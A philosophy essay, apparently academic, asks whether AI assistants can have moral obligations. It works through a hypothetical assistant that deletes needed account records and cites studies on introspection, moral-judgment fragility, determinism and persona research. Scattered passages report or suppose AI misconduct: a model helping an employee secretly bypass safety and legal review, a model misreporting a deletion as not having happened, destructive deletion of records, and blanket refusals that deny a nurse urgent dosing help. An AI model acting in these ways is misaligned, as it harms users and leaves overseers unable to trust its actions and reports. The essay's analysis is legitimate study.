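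Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal states a model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much each state raises or lowers the chance of a given word appearing now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whatever the conversation is about. Only a few of these concepts are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's processing happens outside them. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

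In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the concepts this training had added, such as "honest", undid most of the improvement. So what a model would say about its reasons can be connected to what it does. But the explanation for a particular deletion might still lie in the much larger part of the processing that the model can't report.

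It is also unclear whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same data to predict the first. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no more closely than they tracked those of other models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

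*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports contrary evidence. As a model's behaviour changed during training, its explanations followed the new behaviour, even though its training examples still described the old one. But an accurate self-description need not come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers had given random preferences. After further training, the weight the models reported giving each factor correlated at about 0.75 with the weight they actually gave it. They may have observed their own decisions or stored the preferences as facts about themselves, as a person may know he is stingy only because his friends have told him.

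### Changing one fact at a time

Outsiders don't need a system's explanations to test whether it responds to reasons. They can change one morally relevant fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Then they can do the same with an irrelevant detail.

Karvonen and colleagues asked a model called Gemma-3-27B to explain a piece of code, and it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which made no difference to what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This single change revealed that the names had misled the model. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight, and the researchers traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which explains what the model did but hardly justifies it.

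Suppose that a user asks the database assistant only to tidy up, without telling it to keep anything, and it deletes the closed accounts in 40% of runs. A tester adds the sentence "The auditors are coming on Monday" in one version and renames the table from "clients" to "customers" in another. There are four broad patterns the results could take:

| What affects the assistant | Original request | Auditors are coming | Table renamed |
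|---|---|---|---|
| The audit only | 40% | 2% | 41% |
| The audit and the name | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| The name only | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Neither | 40% | 39% | 41% |

Adding a sentence changes the wording as well as the facts, so the tester should also try a sentence such as "The plumbers are coming on Monday." She also needs enough runs, because with only 30 of each version, a drop from 40% to 20% could easily be chance.

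A test's wording shouldn't give the answer away either. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that highlight the moral features of a case in advance or look only at the verdict. "The auditors are coming" is a better test than "It would be wrong to delete records the auditors need", because the assistant has to work out why the audit matters. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution, presenting each pair of phrases with and without the word "morally". This can separate a model's response to what happened from its response to a word that signals a moral question.

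### How wording affects models' moral choices

Much of the published evidence is about changes that shouldn't matter. In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

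Cheung and colleagues report that in a second study, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". This can make their advice inconsistent. If a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, a model might say no, but it might also say no if she asks whether she should keep quiet, which amounts to advising her to report it. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people's answers stayed relatively stable when the researchers reworded the dilemmas. A third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and found both biases in models but not in people.

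Even smaller changes can matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas in which the people had different protected attributes, such as race or sex, and found significant biases in all nine over 50,400 trials. A person's race can be relevant to a moral decision, but it is rarely a reason to rescue one person before another.

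*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports more mixed results from a larger study, which used 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and four models. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is close to chance variation, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Task format mattered most. Verdicts often changed when the models had to explain before giving a verdict or received the post without instructions, and only 35.7% stayed the same across all three formats.

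Some of the changes in point of view may be relevant to the verdict. A man who describes his own quarrel has a motive to make himself look good, so a careful reader may trust his account less than the same story from a neutral narrator. The study also included edits that plausibly should affect the verdict. When a narrator added that this wasn't the first time he had reacted this way, models blamed him more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva classify the sentence as a persuasion cue, but a history of similar behaviour can be a good reason for blame. The effect of the task's format is harder to justify, because the format contains no information about who did what.

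In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, people's choices depended less on wording than the models' did, which weakens the comparison between people and models that don't know their own reasons. A teacher can be wrong about why she gave a mark and still mark essays fairly consistently. If a model misreports its reasons and its choices also change with the wording, we have less evidence that it was responding to reasons. However, there are now more capable models than GPT-4o and the four in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, and they may be more consistent.

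### What a pass or a failure would show

An assistant passes the test if relevant facts affect what it does and irrelevant ones don't. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, because they have to balance being helpful, honest and harmless. Someone who must comment on a friend's mediocre novel faces a similar conflict, and no fixed rule settles what to say. She thinks meeting Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reacting to reasons is enough for agency.

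That is plausible for reasons that come from what users want, but moral obligations also require the assistant to respond to other people's interests. One successful comparison wouldn't show that it does. If the assistant keeps accounts that auditors need, it should also keep them when they are needed for a court case or a customer's pension claim. If it doesn't, it may only have learned not to delete accounts when auditors are involved.

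Even if an assistant passes consistently, that might not show understanding. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. A tester could make imitation less likely by inventing new cases, such as a town where people prove who owns a field by the knots in a rope, and seeing whether the assistant hesitates before tidying up the ropes. If it does well in many such cases, the claim that it is only copying examples becomes much harder to defend. It could still lack feelings or a sense of itself, which this test doesn't measure.

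If mentioning the audit makes no difference, the assistant may have overlooked the sentence, or it may have understood it and given more weight to tidiness. The tester can check whether it overlooked the sentence by asking it who is coming on Monday. An assistant that never deletes closed accounts would also show no change, because the audit would have no deletions to prevent. Never deleting them might be a sensible policy, so the tester would need to try a case where there is a good reason to delete them. If the assistant recognises the relevant facts but none of them ever affects what it does with the accounts, it lacks rational control over deleting them. It would then have had no obligation to keep them, even if it apologised convincingly for the deletion.

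An assistant that is influenced by an irrelevant detail may still be able to respond to reasons. A landlord who replies less often to applicants with foreign names still ought to treat them fairly, and he can if he is able to recognise why their names don't matter. An assistant affected by both the audit and the table's name could likewise have an obligation to keep the accounts, if it can respond to the audit even when the name makes it less likely to keep them. The tester can check this by making both changes at once.

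The difficulty of the case matters too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. If two verdicts are equally defensible, a model that switches between them hasn't violated an obligation to choose a particular one. It would be more worrying if a new label alone made the assistant delete records it knew the auditors needed.

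## When training fixed how the system acts

An assistant that keeps closed accounts whenever an auditor, a court or a pensioner needs them seems to respond to reasons. But it does so because training made it that way, and some people will think that it therefore has no more obligations than a kettle. This thought runs together three objections:

- Training determined the output, so the assistant couldn't have produced a different one.
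- The developers chose the assistant's dispositions, so it was carrying out their choices and not its own.
- The assistant ran through a trained routine and never deliberated.

Determinism, design and the absence of deliberation can each occur without the others. A world that nobody designed could still be deterministic. Developers could choose a system's dispositions and leave some of its outputs to chance. A goalkeeper dives for the ball without deliberating, although nobody designed him.

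### Whether determinism would remove obligations

Determinism is the thesis that at any moment there is only one physically possible future. A model's output depends on both its training and the text it receives. With the randomness switched off, the trained weights and the text together determine the output, at least in principle.

If determinism means that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, then "ought implies can" entails that a man who breaks a promise had no obligation to keep it, because he couldn't have kept it. The principle doesn't remove the obligations that people fulfil, since someone who keeps a promise was able to keep it.

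To remove her obligation as well, one needs the premise that "ought" also implies "able not to". Haji, in *Obligation, Responsibility, and History*, argues for it roughly as follows:

1. If you ought to refrain from something, it is impermissible for you to do it.
2. If it is impermissible for you to do something, you can do it.
3. If you ought to refrain from something, you can refrain from it.
4. So if you ought to refrain from something, you can do it and you can also refrain from it.
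5. Obligations to do things require the same control as obligations to refrain from things.
6. So if you ought to do something, you can do it and you can also refrain from it.

If determinism means the woman could not break her promise, then she had no obligation to keep it, and nobody has any obligations.

Haji supports the second step with a story about Ergon, an infallible mind reader. You want to run over your enemy Betty, but Ergon protects her. If you try, he will remove your desire to kill her and give you an irresistible desire to steer around her. You can't intentionally kill Betty, so sparing her is unalterable for you. Haji thinks that nobody can be obligated to bring about what is unalterable, such as tomorrow's sunrise. He concludes that you can't be obligated to spare Betty, so killing her can't be impermissible for you.

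Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, answers with a case about herself. She is psychologically incapable of taking a chainsaw to a healthy child's arms, even for money. She deserves no praise for leaving children's arms alone, since nothing could be easier for her, but it would be very strange if her horror at it released her from the obligation. She also points out that she doesn't know whether she would physically succeed if she tried to stab the first person she met, but doesn't need to find out to know that it would be wrong.

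Elzein thinks that "ought implies can" is plausible because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it isn't unreasonable to demand what somebody is bound to do anyway. Other kinds of reasons work the same way. A starving man who can't resist eating still has good reason to eat. We have no obligation to make the sun rise because the sunrise doesn't depend on our intentions, whereas leaving a child unharmed does. This explanation is better than Haji's because it gives the natural verdict in both cases.

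Without the extra premise, determinism would show only that nobody ever violates an obligation. Elzein argues that even this would make little difference to people deciding what to do. In her example, Ada's rich uncle collapses while she is alone with him. He was about to change his will, which leaves everything to her and would leave his two small children destitute. If Ada walks away, it will turn out that she couldn't have called an ambulance and so had no obligation to. But until she decides, she has no more reason to think calling is impossible than to think it is inevitable. And her reasons for calling are her uncle's life and his children's future, which matter just as much whether or not she can violate an obligation.

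The conclusion is much harder to accept when we apply it to past actions. It implies that the database assistant violated no obligation by deleting the accounts, and that no embezzler has ever violated one either.

Human brains may not be deterministic either, but on Haji's account chance doesn't restore obligations. In another version of his story, Ergon leaves it to chance whether you steer to the left or right of Betty, and Haji denies that either could be obligatory, because which one you do is a matter of luck. So switching a model's randomness back on wouldn't give it obligations it lacked before.

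### What it means to be able to do otherwise

The argument from determinism also depends on what "can" means. Pereboom (2024), in *Obligation and Responsibility*, a review of Haji's book of the same name, describes a strong and a weak sense. Determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise in the strong sense, which requires that you could do so with exactly the same past and laws of nature. It doesn't rule out the ability in the weak sense, which requires only that you would do otherwise if the past or the laws were slightly different.

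Pereboom gives the example of Mario, a native Italian speaker who is fluent in English. In an Italian restaurant in New York, with an Italian waiter and menus in both languages, he orders in English. It seems true that he could have ordered in Italian, even if determinism holds. So we often use the weak sense even when talking about what someone could do on a particular occasion.

Haji worries that the weak sense allows too much. A sleeping woman keeps her general ability to ride a bicycle, and if we may imagine a different past, we can imagine one in which she is awake and holding the handlebars. If that were enough, she would have the ability that obligations require. Pereboom replies that ordinary cases show where the limit is. A man who has promised to collect a friend from the airport has no obligation to drive there if he is drunk or his car has broken down, even though he still knows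 how to drive. People can agree on this without a view about determinism.

Engineers can make the same judgment about the assistant. Suppose it deletes the accounts when run with the randomness switched off. If it keeps them under nearly every slight rewording of the request, it could have kept them in the sense in which Mario could have ordered in Italian. If it keeps them only after further training, it is more like the drunk man, who could have driven if he had been sober.

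Pereboom adds that even if determinism did remove obligations, claims about what ought to be the case could still be true in an evaluative sense. In that sense, the accounts still ought to be in the database.

### Manipulated people

Developers, unlike the laws of nature, want something. If a system has the dispositions that other people wanted it to have, it may seem more like a victim of manipulation than an agent with obligations of its own.

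In a case from Portmore, a neuroscientist kidnaps a man who cares about animals and operates on his brain. The operation destroys his capacity to recognise the moral reasons against harming animals, and an implant gives him a strong desire to kill dogs. He wakes up and kills his neighbour's dog. He had voluntary control, because he could have refrained for any reason he took to be sufficient. But since he couldn't recognise the moral reasons against killing the dog, Portmore concludes that he lacked rational control, that refraining was not an option for him, and that he isn't accountable.

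This is the right result, but it tells us little about manipulation, because the operation changed the man's capacities as well as giving him an unusual history. A tumour that destroyed the same capacity would have left him just as unable to see why he should leave the dog alone. To test whether history matters in itself, we need a case where the manipulated person can still respond to moral reasons.

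Pereboom's best-known argument, published in 2001, does this with four versions of one murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White because he expects to gain. He reasons about it, nothing compels him, he approves of his own motives, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough.

- In case 1, neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain by remote control. They push him into selfish reasoning just before he decides, knowing that he will then kill White.
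- In case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill her.
- In case 3, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
- In case 4, Plum had an ordinary childhood in a deterministic world and ended up reasoning in the same way.

Pereboom thinks that Plum doesn't deserve blame in case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to change this. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in case 4 and that, if determinism is true, nobody else does either.

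Some critics look for a relevant difference between the cases, and may say, for instance, that someone whose thoughts depend on a remote control isn't really reasoning for himself. Others take the cases in reverse order. They say that an ordinary selfish murderer deserves blame even if determinism is true, so Plum deserves it in the other cases too, however odd that seems. The choice between these replies depends largely on which verdict one finds harder to give up.

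In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, nobody interferes with the agent during his life. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, has excellent self-control, and does what Diana wanted because after careful thought he judged it best. If Ernie isn't free, and the origin of his zygote isn't relevantly different from that of any other zygote in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is free. Mele presents this as a serious problem for people who think freedom is compatible with determinism, but he doesn't claim that it refutes them.

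Training a model from scratch is more like Ernie's case than the dog-killer's. The neuroscientist overrode values that the dog-killer already had, but there was no earlier Ernie for Diana to manipulate, just as there is no assistant with its own values before pretraining. Retraining is better described as manipulation when someone takes a finished assistant that responds well to moral reasons and trains it to deceive pensioners. Sekatskaya argues that a digital agent's character develops freely if changes come from within and fit its "stable personality frame", but not if programmers impose them. This frame consists of the agent's lasting preferences, reasoning abilities and higher-order goals.

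### Whether history affects obligation or only blame

Philosophers who think that history matters usually appeal to cases like Sally's, which Pereboom takes from Haji's book. Sally is kind and decent until manipulators give her evil values, and she murders George. They then restore her old values. When she killed George, she met every condition for responsibility that doesn't concern the past. Haji and Mele find it intuitive that she isn't blameworthy. Fischer and Ravizza also give history a role by requiring that the mechanism behind an action be the agent's own.

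Those who think only present capacities matter have to say that Sally deserves the same blame as any other murderer with her values. That seems harsh, especially once she is herself again and horrified by what she did. Pereboom defends a milder view, in which blame is moral protest that aims at goals like reform and reconciliation and doesn't assume the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. He thinks we may protest against what Sally did if the manipulators never restore her old values, because she responds to moral reasons and the protest may improve her. He requires her to have this responsiveness and a fairly consistent personality, but doesn't require her values to be her own in Haji's sense.

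Haji accepts that history matters for blame but denies that it matters for obligation. According to Pereboom, Haji's reason is that judgments of responsibility are primarily about agents, whereas judgments of obligation are primarily about acts. Sally's history may show that the murder doesn't reflect badly on her, but it doesn't make killing George permissible.

Haji's view fits what we would say to Sally beforehand. If she had asked a friend whether to kill George, "Don't" would have been good advice that she could take, and the friend wouldn't have needed to know where her values came from. A friend of the dog-killer could only have tried to stop him, since he could no longer see any moral reason to spare the dog.

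An AI system's origin could excuse it from blame even if it still has obligations. To establish that it has none, one would have to show that training left it unable to respond to the relevant reasons.

### Whether design is a kind of manipulation

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that the way machines come into existence prevents them from being responsible. A responsible agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm they may do. Courtenage allows that a machine might seem to meet all three conditions, but thinks its design prevents it from controlling its actions.

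His argument uses a distinction between limiting what somebody can choose and interfering with how they choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly stops Y from doing anything that would spare Z. Y may still be responsible for hurting Z, because Y may really want to hurt Z. But if X plants beliefs and desires in Y's mind so that Y can't even conceive of an alternative, Y isn't responsible. Robert Kane calls the second case "covert nonconstraining control", because the victim acts on his own desires and doesn't notice the control.

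Courtenage thinks designers do the same to machines. A design sets a goal and the means of reaching it, and it has to shape what the machine seeks, or nobody could rely on the machine to achieve the goal. Companies and universities also have designs, which are their charters and policies, but he thinks they escape the problem because they consist of people with free will, who can bring in values from outside the design. A machine has users and developers but doesn't consist of them.

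He also rejects two ways a machine might escape its original design. Randomness doesn't help, because the instruction to follow the random result is part of that design. Rewriting its own code doesn't help either, because the machine will judge which changes to make by standards that come from the original design.

The examples of Y and the dog-killer are weak evidence about the role of history for the same reason. If Y can't conceive of sparing Z, Y has lost the capacity to respond to reasons to spare Z, and this loss is enough to explain why Y is excused. Being designed needn't remove that capacity. The argument about rewriting code also proves too much if it applies to people. A woman who re-examines the values her parents taught her has to use standards that came from her upbringing, her genes and her later experience, and she didn't choose any of them independently of earlier influences.

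Upbringing is the obvious test for the comparison between design and manipulation. Suppose two doctors want their daughter to become a doctor who cares about her patients. They choose her school and bedtime stories with this in mind, praise her when she is kind, and succeed completely. Years later, a patient asks her whether his tumour has come back. She has a duty not to lie to him, and it would be absurd to say the duty belongs to her parents because they made her honest on purpose.

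Courtenage can reply that the doctor's parents left her enough freedom, because he concedes that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot that has the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, but must learn for itself how to do so. He compares this with the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that we can live freely under the influence of educators and other people as long as the influence stays below some threshold.

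But Courtenage doesn't say how to measure the threshold. It can't depend simply on how much other people influenced someone, since a strict education in medical ethics may greatly influence a student and also make her better at noticing what her patients need. If it depends on whether she can still recognise reasons and act on them, including reasons her educators would dislike, then it depends on her present capacities after all.

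Parents have one child at a time, with a temperament of her own, while developers can train a model repeatedly, test it, and discard every version they don't like. This makes developers answerable for much more, but it doesn't by itself reduce what the finished system can do.

The comparison with manipulation is weakest when designers aim for reasons-responsiveness itself. Suppose that developers reward an assistant for noticing when an instruction would harm somebody, even if the instruction comes from their own company. A letting agency later asks it to archive all unread messages more than a week old. One of them is from a tenant who smells gas, so the assistant stops and tells the agency. The developers never thought about gas leaks, and they got what they wanted only because the assistant responded to the danger. If their training counted as manipulation, teaching a pupil to think for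 herself would count too.

A company might also do the opposite and train a sales assistant so that a customer's debts never affect what it recommends, however clearly she describes them. This assistant is in the same position as the dog-killer with regard to her debts. It would have no obligation to stop selling her things she can't afford, and the company would be at fault for building it that way.

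### Acting for a reason without deliberating

The remaining objection is that a trained system just reacts, while an agent with obligations thinks about what to do before acting. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have shown why acting for reasons can't always require thinking first.

People must do some things for reasons without deliberating first, because deliberating is itself something they often do for reasons. A juror may go through the evidence a second time because a man's liberty is at stake. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would already have deliberated about whether to go through it again. If she did that for a reason too, she would have deliberated about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end.

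Arpaly and Schroeder think of deliberation as a tool that helps us respond to reasons better. We already have to be able to respond to reasons in order to use it. The regress might stop if deliberation just happens to people and isn't something they do for reasons, but then it would be hard to explain why an action counts as done for a reason only when something that isn't done for reasons comes before it.

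Portmore, following Derek Parfit, says we respond to a reason when our awareness of the fact that gives us the reason leads us to believe, want or do something. On this view, we needn't also judge that the fact is a reason, or know that we are responding to it.

Peter Railton uses the term "fluent agency" for skilled action that adapts to a situation without deliberation, as when a good driver brakes for a child. Deliberation also depends on such skills. Someone weighing a job offer has to notice which facts are relevant and when she has thought long enough, and she can't settle each of these questions by deliberating further.

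The regress applies literally to a language model. If a model had to write a reasoning trace before it could respond to a reason, it would need an earlier trace to write the first word of that one in response to a reason, and so on. So if a model can respond to reasons at all, it must sometimes do so without a trace. An assistant that immediately declines to delete records, without writing any reasoning, may be as responsive to reasons as one that writes three pages first. But speed isn't evidence of responsiveness either, since a knee reflex is also fast.

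Automatic behaviour is more troubling if the agent can never reconsider it. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, admits that people mostly follow moral rules out of habit, without examining them. He thinks they are still autonomous because they could question the rules and change their behaviour if the rules proved unjustified. An assistant might meet this standard within a single conversation. Suppose it habitually ends messages with a cheerful phrase, and a user explains that the recipients have just lost a relative. If the assistant sees the problem and drops the phrase, its habit was open to review, even if another instance will need the same explanation tomorrow.

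### Refusals that no reason can change

Developers may want to put some behaviour beyond review, so they could train a model to refuse every request of a certain kind, whatever the user says. If the model then refuses to help a poisoner, it does what an agent in its position ought to do. But it may not be fulfilling an obligation, just as we wouldn't say that a man in a coma fulfils his duty to be honest by telling no lies.

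Podschwadek argues that full moral autonomy includes the option of deliberately acting immorally. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, whose drunk and bad-tempered colleague Frank is blocking a doorway. MU14 believes that tasing Frank would clear the doorway, but also that this would be wrong and that it is good to let this belief guide its actions. An agent that can accept a moral belief as a guide to action can also reject it. MU14 might decide, for example, that the rules it received contradict one another too often to be worth following. If its designers made it unable to reject moral beliefs, Podschwadek says, MU14 would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good.

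His argument is mainly about praise, though he also thinks that we would have no basis for making moral demands on an agent that couldn't evaluate its own desires and beliefs. Haji's view leads to a similar conclusion about obligation. Coffman's *Luck's Mischief*, a review of another book by Haji, sets out two premises of this view. The first is that if you morally shouldn't do something, you can intentionally do it or intentionally omit it. The second is that if you can neither stop believing that you shouldn't do it nor acquire any motivation to do it, you can't intentionally do it. Together they imply that someone who can't change in either of these ways has no moral obligation not to do it.

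Elzein's inability to maim a child is less rigid than it may seem. She specifies that the child is healthy, and sets aside the case of a child with gangrene who will die without an amputation. She can't be bribed into cutting off a child's arms, but she may still be able to agree to an operation. She can't harm a child for a bad reason, because she sees clearly how bad the reason is.

Podschwadek is right that a moral agent must be able to examine its rules, but it doesn't follow that the agent must be able to break the good ones. Elzein can ask herself why it is wrong to maim children, and find the answer convincing every time. A real possibility that she would do it anyway wouldn't make her any more of a moral agent.

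By contrast, a refusal that really is insensitive to every reason neither fulfils nor violates an obligation, on Portmore's view. Suppose a model refuses all questions about lethal doses, whether they come from a poisoner or from a nurse who has just given a patient ten times the intended amount and needs to know what to do. Nothing either of them could say would change the response. The model then has no rational control over whether it refuses, so neither answering nor refusing is an option for it in Portmore's sense. It does nothing wrong by refusing the nurse, and it doesn't fulfil an obligation by refusing the poisoner.

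A refusal to do something that could hardly ever be justified, such as helping a stranger make nerve gas, is harder to classify. If there is never a good enough reason to help, a model that understands this perfectly and a model that blindly follows a rule will both refuse every time. A tester can still tell them apart by changing what the request is about instead of arguing for it. A model that understands the danger will tell a doctor how to treat a patient who has inhaled nerve gas, and will notice when someone asks for the recipe in harmless-looking pieces without naming the product. A model that blindly follows a rule is likely to refuse the doctor and give the other user the recipe. The first model's refusal could fulfil an obligation of its own, even though no argument could ever persuade it to help.

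A blind refusal can still fulfil somebody else's obligation. A gambler who has promised her family to stop might ask the local casino to bar her. When the doorman later turns her away despite her pleading, she is keeping her promise through her earlier arrangement. Developers who can't yet make a model tell poisoners from nurses may be in a similar position, and a blind refusal may be their best way to avoid helping poisoners. They would then also have an obligation to the nurse, perhaps to include a poisons hotline number in the refusal.

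## When the choice is spread over components, copies and people

"The assistant deleted the accounts" sounds like a statement about a single agent, as "the archivist burned the letters" is. But many things lie behind an assistant's messages. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists model weights, retrieved memories, instructions from the company, safety filters, search tools, and software that may call several models in turn. It argues that anyone who infers a mental state from what a system writes must specify which thing has that state. The same applies to obligations. If the assistant ought to have kept the accounts, something had that duty, and there are at least five candidates:

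- The weights, which every copy of the model shares.
- The instance that worked on this database.
- The character that the messages present, such as a polite and careful helper.
- The model together with its software, including the program that executes tool calls.
- A group of instances, if the company split the job among several.

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, describes work by Douglas and colleagues that adds a sixth candidate, the lineage of successive versions, and tests whether models can adopt each candidate as a description of themselves. Loi points out that a model's adopting a description doesn't show that the description is true.

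The weights are the weakest candidate because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Bad weights may explain why the accounts are gone, but if the weights ought to have been better, that directive applies to the people who trained them.

### What a user is talking to

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), compares several of these candidates without assuming that language models have minds. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever is going on inside it. Quasi-desires work the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Finding the bearer of a model's quasi-beliefs therefore identifies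 a candidate for having obligations, but doesn't show that it has any.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out Chalmers's five requirements for whatever we are talking to. It should actually process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones that a theory of the system attributes to it.

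The model itself doesn't meet these requirements, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently with different users. Hardware doesn't meet them either, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many people's conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example when a question needs a slower reasoning model, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances, each receiving the conversation so far from the one before.

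Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks nothing lasts through the conversation and that users are under a "persisting interlocutor illusion". He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Detailed notes help the next doctor, but they don't turn her into the previous one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that a doctor has much more in her mind than the notes, whereas a model receives nothing except the text. In a fairer comparison, each new doctor would have the same brain and past experiences as the last. On a psychological theory of identity, such as Derek Parfit's, it is much less clear that the patient would be meeting somebody new.

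Suppose one of Birch's doctors forgets to send off a blood sample, and a colleague reads about it in the notes a week later. The colleague has done nothing wrong, but she ought to tell the patient and take another sample. Likewise, whether a user is talking to the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the start matters for guilt and for making amends, but much less for a duty to tell the user what has happened.

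Beckmann and Butlin think that Birch underestimates how closely the steps are connected. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them at every later token. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). Such links carry the plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". If the conversation moves to another server, the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the transcript, but a different model can't and may end the line with another word. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models contains two minds in succession, if it contains any, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

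Suppose the company uses a large model to run commands and a smaller, cheaper one to write messages to the user. The large model deletes the 4,000 closed accounts, and the small one, which has the log in its context, tells the user that all the accounts still exist. On Chalmers's view, one interlocutor did both. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, one instance deleted the accounts and another misreported the deletion. Either way, the small model had the evidence for a truthful report, so if it could respond to that evidence and had duties, it ought to have reported the deletion. The views differ over whether it misreported its own mistake or another instance's.

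Congdon points out that engineers could in principle alternate between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. If so, coherent text doesn't show that one lasting thing wrote it. On the virtual instance view, this arrangement would give each mind one token at a time, which is too little to reread a command and withdraw it. The combination of models might still reread and withdraw commands reliably. An engineer who wanted to know what controlled the deletion would learn more by testing the combination than by settling where one mind ends and the next begins.

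### Whether the character could have the duty

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that we think of a chatbot as playing a part, so that we can say it "knows" or "thinks" something without ascribing human characteristics that it lacks. But a part is poorly suited to bear real obligations. If an actor playing a murderer really stabs a colleague, the duty he violates is his own rather than his character's. The accounts were really deleted too, so if anything had a duty to keep them, it was whatever played the helpful assistant.

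Some research suggests that the characters a model takes on are more than surface behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions too. In another, researchers found an internal measure of how much a model prefers a task. For the usual assistant, this measure was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it was high for phishing when the model took on an "evil" persona.

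Beckmann and Butlin draw two more candidates from these results: the part of a single conversation during which a persona lasts, and the persona across all the model's conversations. The second candidate would be working on thousands of databases at once, but what it learned in one conversation wouldn't reach the others. It couldn't use the auditors' email from one job to stop a deletion in another, so it is badly placed to control any particular command.

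The first candidate has the opposite problem. Suppose the assistant promises to keep the closed accounts, and a user then talks it into playing a ruthless cost-cutter, which deletes them. If each persona is a separate bearer of obligations, the cost-cutter broke no promise, because it never made one. We wouldn't excuse a man from his promises because he becomes ruthless whenever he puts on a suit. The persona still affects what the instance can do. An assistant that responds to the auditors' needs in its usual character may not do so in another, so engineers should test it in both.

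A familiar style isn't evidence that the same bearer is present either. People who often use Claude can recognise a reply as typical of it, and Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo, though someone else may be playing it.

The instance is usually the best candidate to bear a duty about a particular output, since it receives the reasons and sends the command. But the boundary has to be wider if the company's software passes each proposed command to other models and carries it out only when they agree, because then no single instance decides whether to delete the accounts.

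### Group agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) compares AI systems to organisations such as firms, courts and states. On the theory of group agency that List developed with Philip Pettit, an agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to pursue those goals. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it meets these conditions. So does a firm that believes demand is falling, wants to stay profitable, and closes a factory.

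List argues from two premises that group agency is real and not just a manner of speaking. The first is that we can't make sense of what some organisations do unless we treat them as agents. The second is that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking it has that property. The argument doesn't apply to every collection of people. Nobody needs to treat the pedestrians on a street as one agent, and List says that workers on strike remain separate agents even though they cooperate and share an aim.

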